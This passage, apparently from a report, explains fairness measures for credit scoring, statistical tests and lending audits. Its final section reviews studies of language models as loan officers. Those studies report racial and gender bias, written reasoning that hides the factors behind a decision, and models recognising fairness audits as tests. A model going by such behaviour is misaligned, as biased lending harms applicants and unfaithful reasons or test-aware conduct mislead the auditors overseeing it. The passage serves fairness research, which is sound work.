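Calibration is stricter than sufficiency because the repayment rate must also match the score. For example, among people with a score of 0.9, 90 percent of women and 90 percent of men must repay. Many studies use a cruder version of sufficiency that compares each group's repayment rate among everyone above the cut-off. This rate is the positive predictive value, which Kelley and colleagues used for their Home Credit simulation.

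In the example, 144 of the 150 approved women repay (96 percent), as do 512 of the 560 approved men (91.4 percent). Among those refused, 72 percent of the women and 53 percent of the men would have repaid. Under the crude version of sufficiency, the lender is therefore too strict with women, although it approves them more often than men. The same decisions are unfair to men under statistical parity and fair under equal odds.

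The argument for sufficiency is that a score should mean the same thing for everyone. Kumar and colleagues connect this argument with the legal scholar Deborah Hellman's idea that everyone is entitled to the most accurate test available. If women with a score of 0.8 repay more often than men with the same score, the model leaves out something relevant about the women.

But sufficiency is a weak requirement. Ordinary training tends to satisfy it if the other columns reveal group membership well enough. Kozodoi and colleagues also object that it permits large differences between groups in how many good borrowers get loans. The earlier thin-file example, in which the lender refused safe borrowers, satisfies it perfectly.

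### Why unequal base rates make the definitions conflict

Let $r$ be a group's base rate of repayment, $t$ the share of good borrowers whom the lender approves and $f$ the share of bad ones. The group's approval rate is $rt+(1-r)f$. If $t$ and $f$ are the same for women and men, as equal odds requires, the gap in approval rates is

$$(r_w-r_m)(t-f)$$

In the example this is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 percentage points. It disappears only if the base rates are equal or if $t=f$, which means the model can't tell good borrowers from bad ones.

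The conflict with sufficiency is easiest to see in odds. Among approved applicants, the odds of repayment are

$$\frac{r}{1-r}\times\frac{t}{f}$$

The odds that an applicant is a good borrower start at 4 to 1 for men and 9 to 1 for women. Approval multiplies both by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, raising them to 10.7 to 1 for men (91.4 percent) and 24 to 1 for women (96 percent). Because equal odds requires the same multiplier for both groups, their odds still differ after approval. To bring the share of good borrowers among approved women down to 91.4 percent, the lender would have to loosen its standard for women, approving, say, 95 percent of the good borrowers and 80 percent of the bad ones, which violates equal odds. Hurlin and colleagues credit Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) and another paper with showing that such definitions are incompatible.

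The other paper is by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They proved a similar result for the scores themselves, so it doesn't depend on any cut-off. They considered three conditions:

- Scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who would repay have the same average score in both groups.
- People who would default have the same average score in both groups.

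All three can hold together only if the base rates are equal or the model predicts perfectly. A short calculation shows why. Let $a$ be the average score of people who repay and $b$ the average score of people who default. Calibration means that a group's average score equals its base rate, so $r=ra+(1-r)b$, which rearranges to

$$\frac{r}{1-r}=\frac{b}{1-a}$$

If $a$ and $b$ are the same in both groups, the right-hand side is too, so the base rates must be equal. The exception is perfect prediction, where $a=1$ and $b=0$ and the fraction is undefined. In the example, the left-hand side is 4 for men and 9 for women, so no calibrated score can give both groups the same averages unless it predicts perfectly.

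Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that all three conditions can nearly hold only when one of the exceptions nearly holds. The theorem applies to human judgement as well as algorithms. Kleinberg and colleagues had in mind the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Critics correctly pointed out that its errors fell more heavily on Black defendants, and defenders replied, also correctly, that its scores were equally well calibrated for both races. The paper doesn't recommend any of the three conditions over the others, and that choice can't be settled mathematically.

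### How much the conflict matters in practice

The formulas also show that the conflict is small when the base rates are close. In Home Credit's records, women's repayment rate is 3.1 points higher than men's, so a model with the same $t$ and $f$ as in the example would satisfy equal odds with an approval gap of about 1.6 points.

Kozodoi and colleagues found little conflict between statistical parity and equal odds in seven credit datasets. They compared borrowers under 25 with older ones, measured how far many different models departed from each definition, and ranked the models by the results. The rankings by statistical parity and equal odds were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.95. Rankings by sufficiency had a weak negative correlation with both. They concluded that a lender doesn't need to track both statistical parity and equal odds, and chose equal odds.

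This doesn't contradict the theorem, since a model can be better than its rivals on two definitions without fully satisfying either. Part of the agreement also comes from the formula used for equal odds, which adds the gap among people who default to the gap among people who repay and only then drops the sign, so opposite gaps cancel out. If a model approved 10 percentage points fewer of the good borrowers among young people than among older people, and 10 points more of the bad ones, it would get a perfect result. A model with poor information about young people could easily make these errors. The sum of the two gaps is close to a difference in approval rates, which statistical parity measures. An analyst testing for equal odds should report the two gaps separately.

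### Measuring the size of a gap

The adverse impact ratio is the protected group's approval rate divided by the reference group's. In the example, the ratio for women is 75/70, or 1.07, and it would be 0.93 if men were the protected group.

Analysts often compare this ratio with four-fifths, a threshold from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The threshold is a rule of thumb for hiring and is not part of credit law. According to the National Law Review, the Commission has been planning to rescind its part of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal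 to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines had gone to the White House for review.

The four-fifths rule works badly for lenders that approve most applicants. If a lender approves 93 percent of men and 75 percent of women, the ratio of the two rates is 0.81 and the lender passes, although it refuses women more than three times as often as men. A lender that approves 14 percent of men and 11 percent of women has a ratio of 0.79 and fails, although the gap is 3 percentage points.

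Credit limits and interest rates have no approval rate to compare. For these, and for scores, analysts can use the standardized mean difference:

$$d=\frac{\text{average for women}-\text{average for men}}{\text{standard deviation among all applicants}}$$

If women's credit limits average 8,000 dollars and men's 9,000, with a standard deviation of 5,000, then $d=-0.2$. The formula also works for approvals if an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0. In the example, the 5-point gap divided by the standard deviation of 0.45 gives $d=0.11$. Kumar and colleagues note that this measure has precedent in credit cases, while the adverse impact ratio comes from employment law. Neither measure accounts for differences in creditworthiness between the groups or shows whether a gap could be due to chance.

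### Testing whether a gap could be luck

Hurlin and colleagues proposed one test that covers all these definitions. It extends the $\chi^2$ calculation behind Cramér's V:

$$F=\sum_{k}\sum_{u}\sum_{v}\frac{(n_{uvk}-e_{uvk})^2}{e_{uvk}}$$

For statistical parity, $u$ is the decision and $v$ is gender, and there is only one class $k$, containing everybody. $n_{uvk}$ is the actual number of people in each cell, such as approved women, and $e_{uvk}$ is the number to expect if approval had nothing to do with gender. With 71 percent of all applicants approved, the expected number of approved women is 142 and the actual number is 150. Each of the four cells is off by 8, so

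$$F=64\left(\frac{1}{142}+\frac{1}{58}+\frac{1}{568}+\frac{1}{232}\right)=1.94$$

The analyst compares the test statistic with a chi-squared distribution that has one degree of freedom per class. Here $p$ is about 0.16, so a fair lender could easily produce this 5-point gap by chance.

To test equal odds, the analyst does the same calculation separately for people who repaid and people who defaulted, then adds the results. Both are zero in the example. The test for conditional statistical parity does the same with classes of similar applicants. The test for sufficiency uses bands of scores as the classes, and $u$ is repayment instead of the decision. If the approved and the refused are treated as two bands, the sum is 3.5 + 5.9 = 9.4 with two degrees of freedom, and $p$ is about 0.009.

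So the test would reject sufficiency for this lender, but not statistical parity or equal odds. But most of the evidence against sufficiency comes from refused applicants, whose repayment a real lender can't observe. With only the approved applicants, $p$ rises to 0.06, and the test no longer rejects sufficiency at the usual 5 percent level.

A significance test improves on the four-fifths rule by letting the analyst choose in advance how often a fair model is wrongly flagged as unfair. At the 5 percent level, about one fair model in twenty is flagged. The test doesn't control how often an unfair model passes, which depends on how many people are in the data.

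### What a small or large sample does to the result

Suppose the lender has only 20 female applicants and approves 10 of them, along with 560 of the 800 men. The adverse impact ratio is 0.5/0.7, or 0.71, well below four-fifths. The standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{0.695\times0.305\times\left(\frac{1}{20}+\frac{1}{800}\right)}=0.104$$

where 0.695 is the overall approval rate. The gap of 0.20 is 1.92 standard errors, so $p$ is about 0.055 and the lender passes. (Fisher's exact test, which is better for such small groups, gives about 0.08.)

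With 20 women in the sample, the difference in approval rates is statistically significant only if the lender approves 9 or fewer of them. If the lender's true approval rates were 50 percent for women and 70 percent for men, this would happen in only about 41 percent of samples, so the test would miss the 20-point gap more often than not. With 200 women, it would almost never miss a gap that large. Adding more men would hardly help, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the sample of women.

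At the other extreme, suppose the lender approves 69 percent of 20,000 women and 70 percent of 80,000 men. The ratio of the approval rates is 0.99, but the lender fails the significance test because the 1-point gap is 2.8 standard errors ($p$ is about 0.006).

A confidence interval is more useful than either verdict. For the small lender, the 95 percent interval runs from women being 42 points behind to 2 points ahead, so the data are compatible with both severe discrimination and none. For the large lender, the interval puts women between 0.3 and 1.7 points behind. This gap is real but small, though it still means about 200 fewer loans for women.

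A statistical test can't detect unfairness in a very small group. If a lender refuses 40 percent of applicants, the probability that it refuses all three members of a group by chance is 0.4³, or 6.4 percent, so even three refusals out of three aren't significant at the 5 percent level. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) maps this "no-power" zone. Its method uses an ordinary large-sample test for groups above a minimum size of 30 and a Bayesian test for smaller ones. At the same overall refusal rate, a group of ten needs eight refusals before the method detects unfairness. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) repeats the calculation for nine overall refusal rates. An analyst can use these limits before an audit to see which groups are large enough to be worth testing. The limits matter most for combinations of attributes, such as single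 parents under 25.

The choice of test also affects whether unfairness is detected. *FairTree* (2026) compares ways of finding groups for which a model makes larger errors. In simulations with 500 records, a fluctuation test still had a good chance of finding the problem when the smaller group was 20 percent of the records. A permutation test, which compares the real difference with those in randomly shuffled data, had little chance at any group size, even when the groups were equal. When a test is this weak, finding no problem is poor evidence that a model is fair, even if the data are balanced.

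### Testing real scoring models

Hurlin and colleagues applied their test to six kinds of model trained on the German credit data, whose gender column is unreliable because it groups single men with women. They ran six tests on each model, one for each of the definitions above and one for predictive equality, the half of equal odds that concerns people who default. The table gives the $p$-values for three of the six.

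| Model | Statistical parity, with gender | Statistical parity, without gender | Equal odds, without gender | Sufficiency, without gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.0003 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Decision tree | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Random forest | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| XGBoost | below 0.0001 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| Support vector machine | 0.004 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
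| Neural network | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.17 | 0.49 |

The six models failed 18 of the 36 tests when they included the gender column, and all six failed statistical parity. Without the column, the only two failures were the neural network's, on statistical parity and conditional statistical parity.

Two of the 36 tests failed, which is about as many as chance would produce at the 5 percent level if every model were fair. The neural network's result is somewhat stronger evidence, because its $p$ of 0.007 stays below 0.05 when multiplied by six for the number of models, but it comes from only one model on one small dataset.

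Passing these tests is also weaker evidence of fairness than it seems. If a model approves about 80 percent of applicants, the test detects a gap between the 310 "women" and the 690 "men" only when it reaches about 5 points. A model can therefore pass tests for several conflicting definitions at once, even though they conflict under Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, because the theorem is about the true rates and a small sample can't rule out that all the gaps are zero. The researchers also tested the models on the same records they had trained them on, so the results may not hold for new applicants.

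Their second dataset avoids the last two problems. They trained models on 17,408 of the Taiwanese credit card customers and tested them on 8,575 others. Most models passed again, but XGBoost and the neural network failed statistical parity, and XGBoost also failed equal opportunity. A sample that large lets the test detect gaps of 1 to 2 points, so a pass is stronger evidence that any gap is small.

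#### How tuning changes the verdict

Training a decision tree requires limits on its size, such as the maximum number of questions in a row and the minimum number of borrowers in each final group. Software usually picks these limits by trying many combinations from ranges that the analyst supplies. Hurlin and colleagues changed only these ranges and got a different tree from the same German records. The $p$-value fell from 0.53 to 0.02 for statistical parity and from 0.89 to 0.01 for equal opportunity. The paper describes the new tree as failing virtually all the tests, although it reports four failures out of six.

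The new tree was less accurate than the original, with an AUC of 0.84 instead of 0.89. To check whether the unfairness was just a sign of a worse model, Hurlin and colleagues tried 891 sets of ranges and found 33 trees that failed statistical parity and had an AUC between 0.83 and 0.92. One of the 33 was almost as accurate as the original tree (0.886 against 0.887) but had a $p$ of 0.004. Two analysts could therefore follow the same standard procedure, reach nearly the same accuracy and get opposite results on fairness. This may not happen often, since only 33 of the 891 trees met both conditions, but a lender that tests only its final model would not find out that a fairer one was available.

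### Finding the columns responsible

If a model fails, the next step is to find out which columns are involved. Hurlin and colleagues do this with what they call a Fairness Partial Dependence Plot:

1. Choose a column, such as whether the applicant has a telephone.
2. Give every applicant the same value in that column, for example "no telephone", and leave everything else as it was.
3. Run the existing model on the altered records, without retraining it, and repeat the fairness test.
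4. Do this for every value the column can take, and plot the $p$-values.

If any value lifts $p$ above 0.05, the column is a "candidate variable". The idea is that a column with the same value for everybody can't carry information about gender, alone or combined with other columns.

For the tree that failed, six of the 14 columns it used were candidates. Setting everyone to "no telephone" raised $p$ from 0.02 to 0.52, although having a telephone is only weakly related to either gender or default. A search for columns with a high Cramér's V would have missed it. (Fixing a column at one value can also serve as a remedy.)

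The plot shows which columns the fairness verdict is sensitive to, but not what caused the unfairness. Giving everyone the same value in a column also changes how many people the model approves and makes the model cruder, and a crude enough model treats everyone the same. In one case, setting everyone's current account status to a certain value made the tree approve every applicant, which satisfies statistical parity but doesn't show what role current accounts played. Also, $p$ started at 0.02, so a small change was enough to raise it above 0.05, and some values raised it only to 0.07 or 0.09. The size of the gap before and after would be more informative than whether $p$ crosses 0.05.

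### Measures that mislead when defaults are rare

A fairness measure can also be imprecise because one of the groups it relies on is small. In the example, the approval rate among women who would repay is based on 180 people and has a standard error of 3 percentage points. The rate among women who would default is based on only 20 people and has a standard error of 10 points. One more approval would raise it from 30 to 35 percent. The part of equal odds that concerns defaulters is therefore much harder to measure than the part that concerns good borrowers, and it gets harder as defaults become rarer.

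In *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) listed every possible way to divide 56 people by group, true outcome and predicted outcome, which comes to about 553 million tables. They calculated six fairness measures for each table and examined how the results changed with the share of good outcomes and the share of the protected group.

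| Measure | What it compares between groups | When it becomes unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Approval rates | Only if one group is missing |
| Accuracy equality | Share of correct decisions | Only if one group is missing |
| Equal opportunity | Approval rates among people who repay | Few people repay |
| Predictive equality | Approval rates among people who default | Few people default |
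| Positive predictive parity | Repayment rates among the approved | Outcomes or groups are very unequal |
| Negative predictive parity | Default rates among the refused | Outcomes or groups are very unequal |

Brzezinski and colleagues found the last two the most misleading. When one outcome is much rarer than the other, these measures often show perfect fairness simply because of the imbalance. For example, if 1 percent of women and 2 percent of men default and the lender approves everyone, the repayment rates among the approved are 99 and 98 percent, which looks like a negligible gap even though men are twice as likely to default.

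They then trained six kinds of model on samples of about 1,100 people from the Adult income data, varying the share of high earners from 1 to 99 percent. Statistical parity and accuracy equality stayed fairly steady. Equal opportunity became erratic when there were few high earners, and the two predictive measures even more so. At 1 percent, a sample contains 11 high earners, and only three or four of them are in the third of the records held back for testing. If two of those are women, the approval rate for high-earning women can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. Changing the share of women had much less effect on the measures.

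For lenders, this means equal opportunity is fairly safe, because most borrowers repay. But some credit studies label default as the "positive" outcome, so their "equal opportunity" may refer to the few people who default. Readers have to check which outcome each study counts as positive before comparing results.

The finding that group shares matter little needs more caution. Brzezinski and colleagues treated all 553 million tables as equally likely, including those in which the model is wrong about nearly everyone, and they acknowledge that 56 people is few enough to exaggerate some effects. Their method shows which values a measure can take, but not how far a particular lender's result might be from the truth. That error depends heavily on the number of women, as it did for the lender with 20 female applicants. In the most lopsided tables, four of the six measures usually couldn't be calculated,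 for example because no woman had defaulted.

A measure can be stable and still be a poor test of fairness. Brzezinski and colleagues consider accuracy equality one of the two most reliable measures for imbalanced data. Suppose 950 of 1,000 women and 950 of 1,000 men would repay a loan. The lender refuses all the women who would default and also 50 who would repay, and it approves every man. It is right about 95 percent of each group, so accuracy equality holds. But the lender wrongly refuses 50 women and no men, while approving all 50 men who would default.

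## What lenders' own loan records show

An auditor with access to a lender's records can compare each group's approval rates, the decisions on applicants with similar records, or each group's default rates. Any of these comparisons can suggest discrimination where there is none or miss it where it exists. Coots and colleagues instead compared the profit on loans to each group in their audit of a US fintech platform, where software approves and prices personal loans with no human involvement. They concluded that women were paying too much for their level of risk, while men and Black borrowers got relatively good terms.

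### Why the usual comparisons mislead

Approval rates alone can't show whether a lender is fair, because differences in risk can cause a gap between groups or hide unfair treatment when rates are equal. Auditors often use a regression to compare applicants with the same income, credit score and other recorded risk factors, but they rarely have all the data the lender used. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) found that recorded risk factors, such as minority applicants' lower credit scores, explained most of the racial gap in US mortgage refusals and left 1 to 2 percentage points unexplained. The paper then used recommendations from government underwriting software, which doesn't receive applicants' race, to show that its own data lacked some risk factors. These missing factors explained at least part of the remaining gap, so it would have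 been wrong to attribute all of it to unfair treatment by lenders.

With a complete set of columns, any model that doesn't use gender passes automatically, even if it overestimates the risk of every woman. The same is true of conditional statistical parity.

Default rates seem to avoid both problems. If approved women default less often than approved men, it looks as if the lender held women to a higher standard. But suppose a lender knows everyone's true risk and approves anyone whose risk of default is below 10 percent:

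| True risk of default | Decision | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Approved | 500 | 200 |
| 8% | Approved | 300 | 500 |
| 15% | Refused | 200 | 300 |

In group A, 34 of the 800 borrowers are expected to default (4.3 percent), compared with 44 of the 700 in group B (6.3 percent). The lender applied the same cut-off to everyone, but group B's higher default rate makes it seem more lenient toward that group. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. A lender's standard is reflected in how it treats people at the margin, close to the cut-off, while the average default rate also depends on how many borrowers are far from it.

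The same problem can hide discrimination. Suppose the lender refuses 300 of the 500 people in group B who have an 8 percent risk, while still approving everyone in group A with that risk. Group B's default rate falls only to 5 percent, which is still higher than group A's, so the lender appears to favour group B even though it is discriminating against it.

### The profit test

The economist Gary Becker proposed looking at profit instead. A lender that sets interest rates by risk charges risky borrowers more, and if it judges the risk correctly, the extra interest makes up for the extra defaults. Loans to each group should then earn similar returns, even if one group is much riskier.

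Take a one-year loan on which a defaulter pays back nothing. To earn 8 percent on average from borrowers whose risk of default is $d$, the lender must charge an interest rate $i$ such that

$$(1-d)(1+i)=1.08$$

This gives interest rates of 10.2 percent for people with a 2 percent risk and 17.4 percent for people with an 8 percent risk. Groups A and B would both return 8 percent, despite their different default rates. Suppose the lender thinks certain women have an 8 percent risk when their risk is 7 percent. It charges them 17.4 percent and earns 0.93 × 1.174 − 1, or about 9.2 percent. An unusually high return from a group therefore suggests that the lender is overcharging that group.

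Real loans are repaid monthly, so Coots and colleagues used the internal rate of return, which is the annual rate $\rho$ that solves

$$P=\sum_{t}\frac{c_t}{(1+\rho)^{t/12}}$$

where $P$ is the total lent to a group and $c_t$ is what its borrowers paid back in month $t$. An auditor needs only the repayments and each borrower's group, and doesn't have to see the lender's model. In effect, the test applies the idea behind sufficiency to prices: people who pay the same rate should turn out to be equally risky.

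### The fintech audit

The main data were 79,251 unsecured three-year loans that the platform made in 2019. The platform also supplied the risk variables its model used, which outside researchers seldom get. It had estimated borrowers' gender and race from their names and other details.

| Group | Share of borrowers | Default rate | Average interest rate (APR) | Return to lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
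| Women | 39.6% | 10.5% | 19.6% | 9.1% |
| Men | 43.4% | 11.8% | 19.7% | 8.3% |
| Gender unknown | 17.0% | 12.3% | 19.7% | Not reported |
| Black | 10.4% | 13.4% | 20.2% | 7.7% |
| White | 48.0% | 10.7% | 19.4% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Hispanic | 18.9% | 12.4% | 20.3% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Asian | 6.1% | 10.6% | 19.1% | 8.3–8.8% |

Women defaulted less often than men but paid almost the same average interest rate. Black borrowers defaulted more often than Hispanic borrowers but paid about the same rate. Within each racial group, loans to men earned less than loans to women.

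The 0.8-percentage-point gap between women and men is modest for any one borrower. Cutting the interest rate by that much on the average woman's loan of about $9,400 would save her about $140 over three years.

#### Risk aversion and shopping around

The profit test assumes that the lender wants the same return from everyone, but this platform set higher target returns for riskier loans, as a cautious lender might. That could explain the gaps only if men and Black borrowers were safer and so had lower targets, but they were among the groups with the highest targets and the largest losses. The targets also differed very little between groups. *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*, another version of the same audit by Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, plots average targets for each group that are all close to 6.8 percent.

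Another possibility is that men and Black borrowers shop around more and accept only good offers. In a second dataset of 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023, only 14.7 percent of approved applicants took the platform's loan. Coots and colleagues therefore estimated what the returns would have been if every approved applicant had accepted the loan they first requested. They used a regression that predicted returns from loan size, interest rate and the borrower's estimated risk. The gaps in returns between groups stayed much the same.

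This makes shopping a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. The regression and the risk estimates used in it came from people who had accepted loans. If men who accept loans are riskier than men who decline them, in ways the records don't show, the simulation would wrongly treat both groups as equally risky.

The platform could also have charged more to people who seemed willing to pay more. Coots and colleagues don't count this as a legitimate reason for price gaps between groups, because US courts have not accepted willingness to pay as a justification.

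#### Errors in the risk estimates

The platform withheld its own risk scores, so the researchers trained a substitute model on the same columns, without race or gender, and compared its predictions with actual defaults. The model was accurate for men and for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It slightly overestimated women's risk and clearly underestimated Black borrowers' risk.

The rebuilt model may differ from the real one, but the platform's interest rates provide a separate check because they rise with the platform's own estimate of risk. Among borrowers charged the same rate, women defaulted slightly less often than men, and Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers. The real model therefore probably made the same errors.

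Coots and colleagues then trained a second model that included race and gender, which would be illegal for a US lender to use. Its predictions matched actual default rates in every group. The AUC barely changed, going from 0.665 to 0.667, much as it had when Andreeva and Matuszyk compared car loan models with and without gender. But the decisions would change:

| Group | Change in approval rate | Change in average interest rate |
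|---|---|---|
| Women | +1.5 points | About none |
| Men | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Black applicants | −3 points | +0.8 points |
| White, Hispanic and Asian applicants | About +1 point | About none |

Women would gain mainly through extra approvals. Their average interest rate might not reflect some savings, because newly approved women would be riskier than those the platform already approved and would pay higher rates.

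The law protects both groups, but adding gender would help women, while adding race would mean fewer loans and higher rates for Black applicants. Calibration gives no reason to make the first correction without the second, though someone who objects only to the overcharging of women might want to.

#### What caused the errors

The researchers don't establish why the model misjudged these groups. They suggest, as one possibility among many, that the permitted columns may leave out things that affect default, such as whether a person has friends or family who can help in a crisis.

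A shortage of women in the data is an unlikely cause, since 48 percent of borrowers with an estimated gender were women. As in the Home Credit records, a model without gender can overestimate women's risk even when women aren't a small minority. The pooled-rate formula also fits the result for Black borrowers. They made up about a tenth of the records, so a model without race would predict a default rate for them close to that of other people with the same details. If their own rate was higher, their small share of the records lowered their predicted risk.

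The pattern may not be unique to this platform. Coots and colleagues cite other research in which consumer credit scores underestimated Black borrowers' risk, and one study of subprime borrowers in which the scores overestimated women's risk.

#### How far the audit can be trusted

This is stronger evidence on gender than a simulation because the loans, prices and repayments are real. But it comes from one company, and the three-year loans from 2019 ran through the pandemic, which may have affected women's and men's finances differently.

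Another weakness is that the borrowers' genders and races are estimates. Labelling errors usually shrink the gap between groups, so the true differences may be larger. The platform could not assign a gender to 17 percent of borrowers, and these people defaulted more often than either women or men. Even if all of them were women, women's default rate would rise only to about 11 percent, still below men's 11.8 percent. Assigning the other borrowers to their most likely group, instead of weighting by probability, gave similar results.

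The profit test also can't detect some unfair refusals. If a lender turned away half of its minority applicants at random and priced loans to the other half correctly, returns would still be equal across groups. The audit can therefore assess the platform's prices but not whether it approved the right people, since nobody knows how refused applicants would have repaid.

### Evidence from US mortgages

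Most earlier research on automated lending looked at race in the mortgage market. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) dealt with missing controls by studying loans for which a government-backed institution takes on the risk of default. On these loans, lenders have little reason to charge one borrower more than another for risk, beyond what the institution charges the lender.

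Black and Latino borrowers still paid more than others with equivalent risk, especially in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. The extra payments totalled over $450 million a year. An earlier version of the work, by Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019), put the difference in interest rates on home-purchase mortgages at 0.079 percentage points, or about $160 a year on a $200,000 loan.

Fintech lenders had similar gaps to other lenders on mortgages backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and smaller gaps in some periods on mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration. The 2019 version also found no discrimination in fintech lenders' approvals. Removing the loan officer may therefore reduce discrimination more in approvals than in prices. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* similarly found that automated underwriting was associated with smaller racial gaps in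 access to mortgages but slightly larger gaps in cost. Neither result proves that automation was responsible, because lenders that automate may differ in other ways.

Bartlett and colleagues found that Black mortgage borrowers paid too much, while Black borrowers on the fintech platform paid relatively little for their risk. Both findings can be right, because a mortgage lender that bears little risk can still charge more to people who don't compare offers, and a personal-loan lender that bears all the risk can lose money by underestimating it. The size and direction of unfair pricing can therefore depend on the kind of loan.

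Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, asked who gains when lenders replace traditional statistics with machine learning. They predicted mortgage defaults with both kinds of model and compared each borrower's two scores. In an interview about the research, they reported that machine learning rated about 65 percent of white and Asian borrowers as less risky than the traditional model did, but only about 50 percent of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

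A flexible model could cause this in two ways. It might combine permitted columns to infer a borrower's race, or it might find more complicated links between finances and default. For example, a simple model may give everyone with a certain level of debt the same score, while a flexible one separates those with steady incomes from those without. The group with more irregular incomes then gets lower scores, even if the model doesn't infer race. Fuster and colleagues attribute most of the effect to this greater flexibility in linking finances to default.

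The new scores may describe each borrower more accurately and still widen the gap between groups, so a wider gap isn't evidence that they are wrong. An auditor using statistical parity would object to the change, but one using the profit test might not.

### Interviews with lenders in other countries

*Mindsets and Management* (2025) reports on interviews with fintech companies in countries including Kenya and India. Interviewees said that women received fewer and smaller loans than men, although they observed that women were more likely to repay on time. The gaps were wider in countries with more gender inequality.

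The study links this to models that estimate ability to pay. Women in these countries more often have low or irregular incomes, so such a model limits how much they can borrow, regardless of their repayment record. This may well be unfair, but the interviews aren't enough to establish that. Women's better repayment could be due to inframarginality or to smaller loans, which are easier to repay. Separating these explanations would require loan records showing amounts, prices and repayments by gender.

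### Language models as loan officers

Researchers have also tested whether large language models, the technology behind chatbots, make fair loan decisions. In most of these tests, they change only the applicant's gender, race or name and see whether the decision changes. This can detect decisions based on a protected attribute, but not the problem in the fintech audit, where a model that ignored gender misjudged women's risk.

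Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, gave eight language models real US mortgage applications with the race and credit score altered. The models recommended refusing Black applicants more often and charging them higher interest rates. On average, Black applicants needed credit scores about 52 points higher than white applicants to be approved at the same rate. With GPT-4 Turbo, the main model tested, the approval gap was 8.5 percentage points overall and 13.3 points among applicants with low scores. The study also found gaps when it used names and cities associated with Black people, but no strong evidence of a difference between women and men.

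Black and white borrowers in a matched set of real loans fell behind at similar rates, so repayment differences did not justify the racial gaps. Telling the model to "use no bias" removed the approval gap and cut the interest rate gap from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points. Bowen and colleagues used the task mainly to see how off-the-shelf chatbots respond to customer data, and they don't expect banks to let one approve mortgages.

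Newer models mostly show smaller differences, often in the other direction. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models on 2,500 synthetic loan applications, using pairs that differed in a single characteristic. Five of the models approved women 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points more often than men. They rarely cited gender as a factor in the reasoning they wrote before deciding. In one pair that differed only in a sentence about religion, Claude Sonnet 4 treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem for one applicant and as acceptable for the other. A lender therefore can't rely on a model's written reasons to show that the model ignored a protected attribute.

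Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, asked 18 large language models to score an application for a 10,000-dollar loan from 0 to 100. The finances stayed the same while the description of the applicant varied, for example "a young Black woman". On average, women scored 0.53 points higher than men, and Black applicants scored 0.94 points higher than white ones. Having a degree mattered more, adding 1.54 points. Sixteen of the 18 models scored women higher, but a difference of half a point would change a decision only for applicants very close to the cut-off.

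Stating race and gender so openly may affect the answers. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five recent models loan, job and medical files that differed only in the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons by race or gender was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, though small effects remain possible, particularly when models ranked loan applicants against each other. The models always ranked four identical files under different names equally, and when asked the purpose of the request, they usually answered that it was a test of fairness or bias. They ranked files equally just as consistently when only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed, so the ties may reflect only that the applications were otherwise identical. Either way, such an obvious test is weak evidence of how a model would rank real applicants, whose files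 all differ.

Approval decisions can also look fair when other parts of the process don't. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) found that open models made similar mortgage decisions for matched Black and white names but kept biased associations in their internal calculations. In *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026), teams of language models handled simulated credit applications. Depending on the model and type of loan, approval rates for minority applicants ranged from 1.8 percentage points lower than for other applicants to 3.7 points higher. In every case reported, the teams investigated minority applicants more often, by up to 3.2 points.

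Accuracy is a more basic problem. *Accept or Deny?* (Azime, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) tested ten older open models on loan datasets from Ghana, Germany and the US, all of which contained more men than women. Given each applicant's details as a list of labelled values, with no examples to learn from, none of the models beat a simple logistic regression. Writing the details as ordinary sentences sometimes improved accuracy but tended to widen the gaps between women and men.

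When the models received no examples, they had not learned from these tables, so the shortage of women in the tables can't have caused those gaps. The shortage does make the gaps harder to measure. The Ghanaian table has only 614 records, and the researchers kept a fifth of them for testing. The German table's gender column mixes single men with women.

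## Methods for reducing unfairness and what they cost

A lender that finds an unfair gap between groups can change the records it trains on, the training itself or the decisions of the finished model. It can also train many models and choose one with a smaller gap. Some of these methods need the applicant's gender when the model makes a decision, so many lenders can't use them because they don't know an applicant's gender or aren't allowed to use it. Other methods need it only while the lender builds and tests the model.

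### Collecting and resampling records

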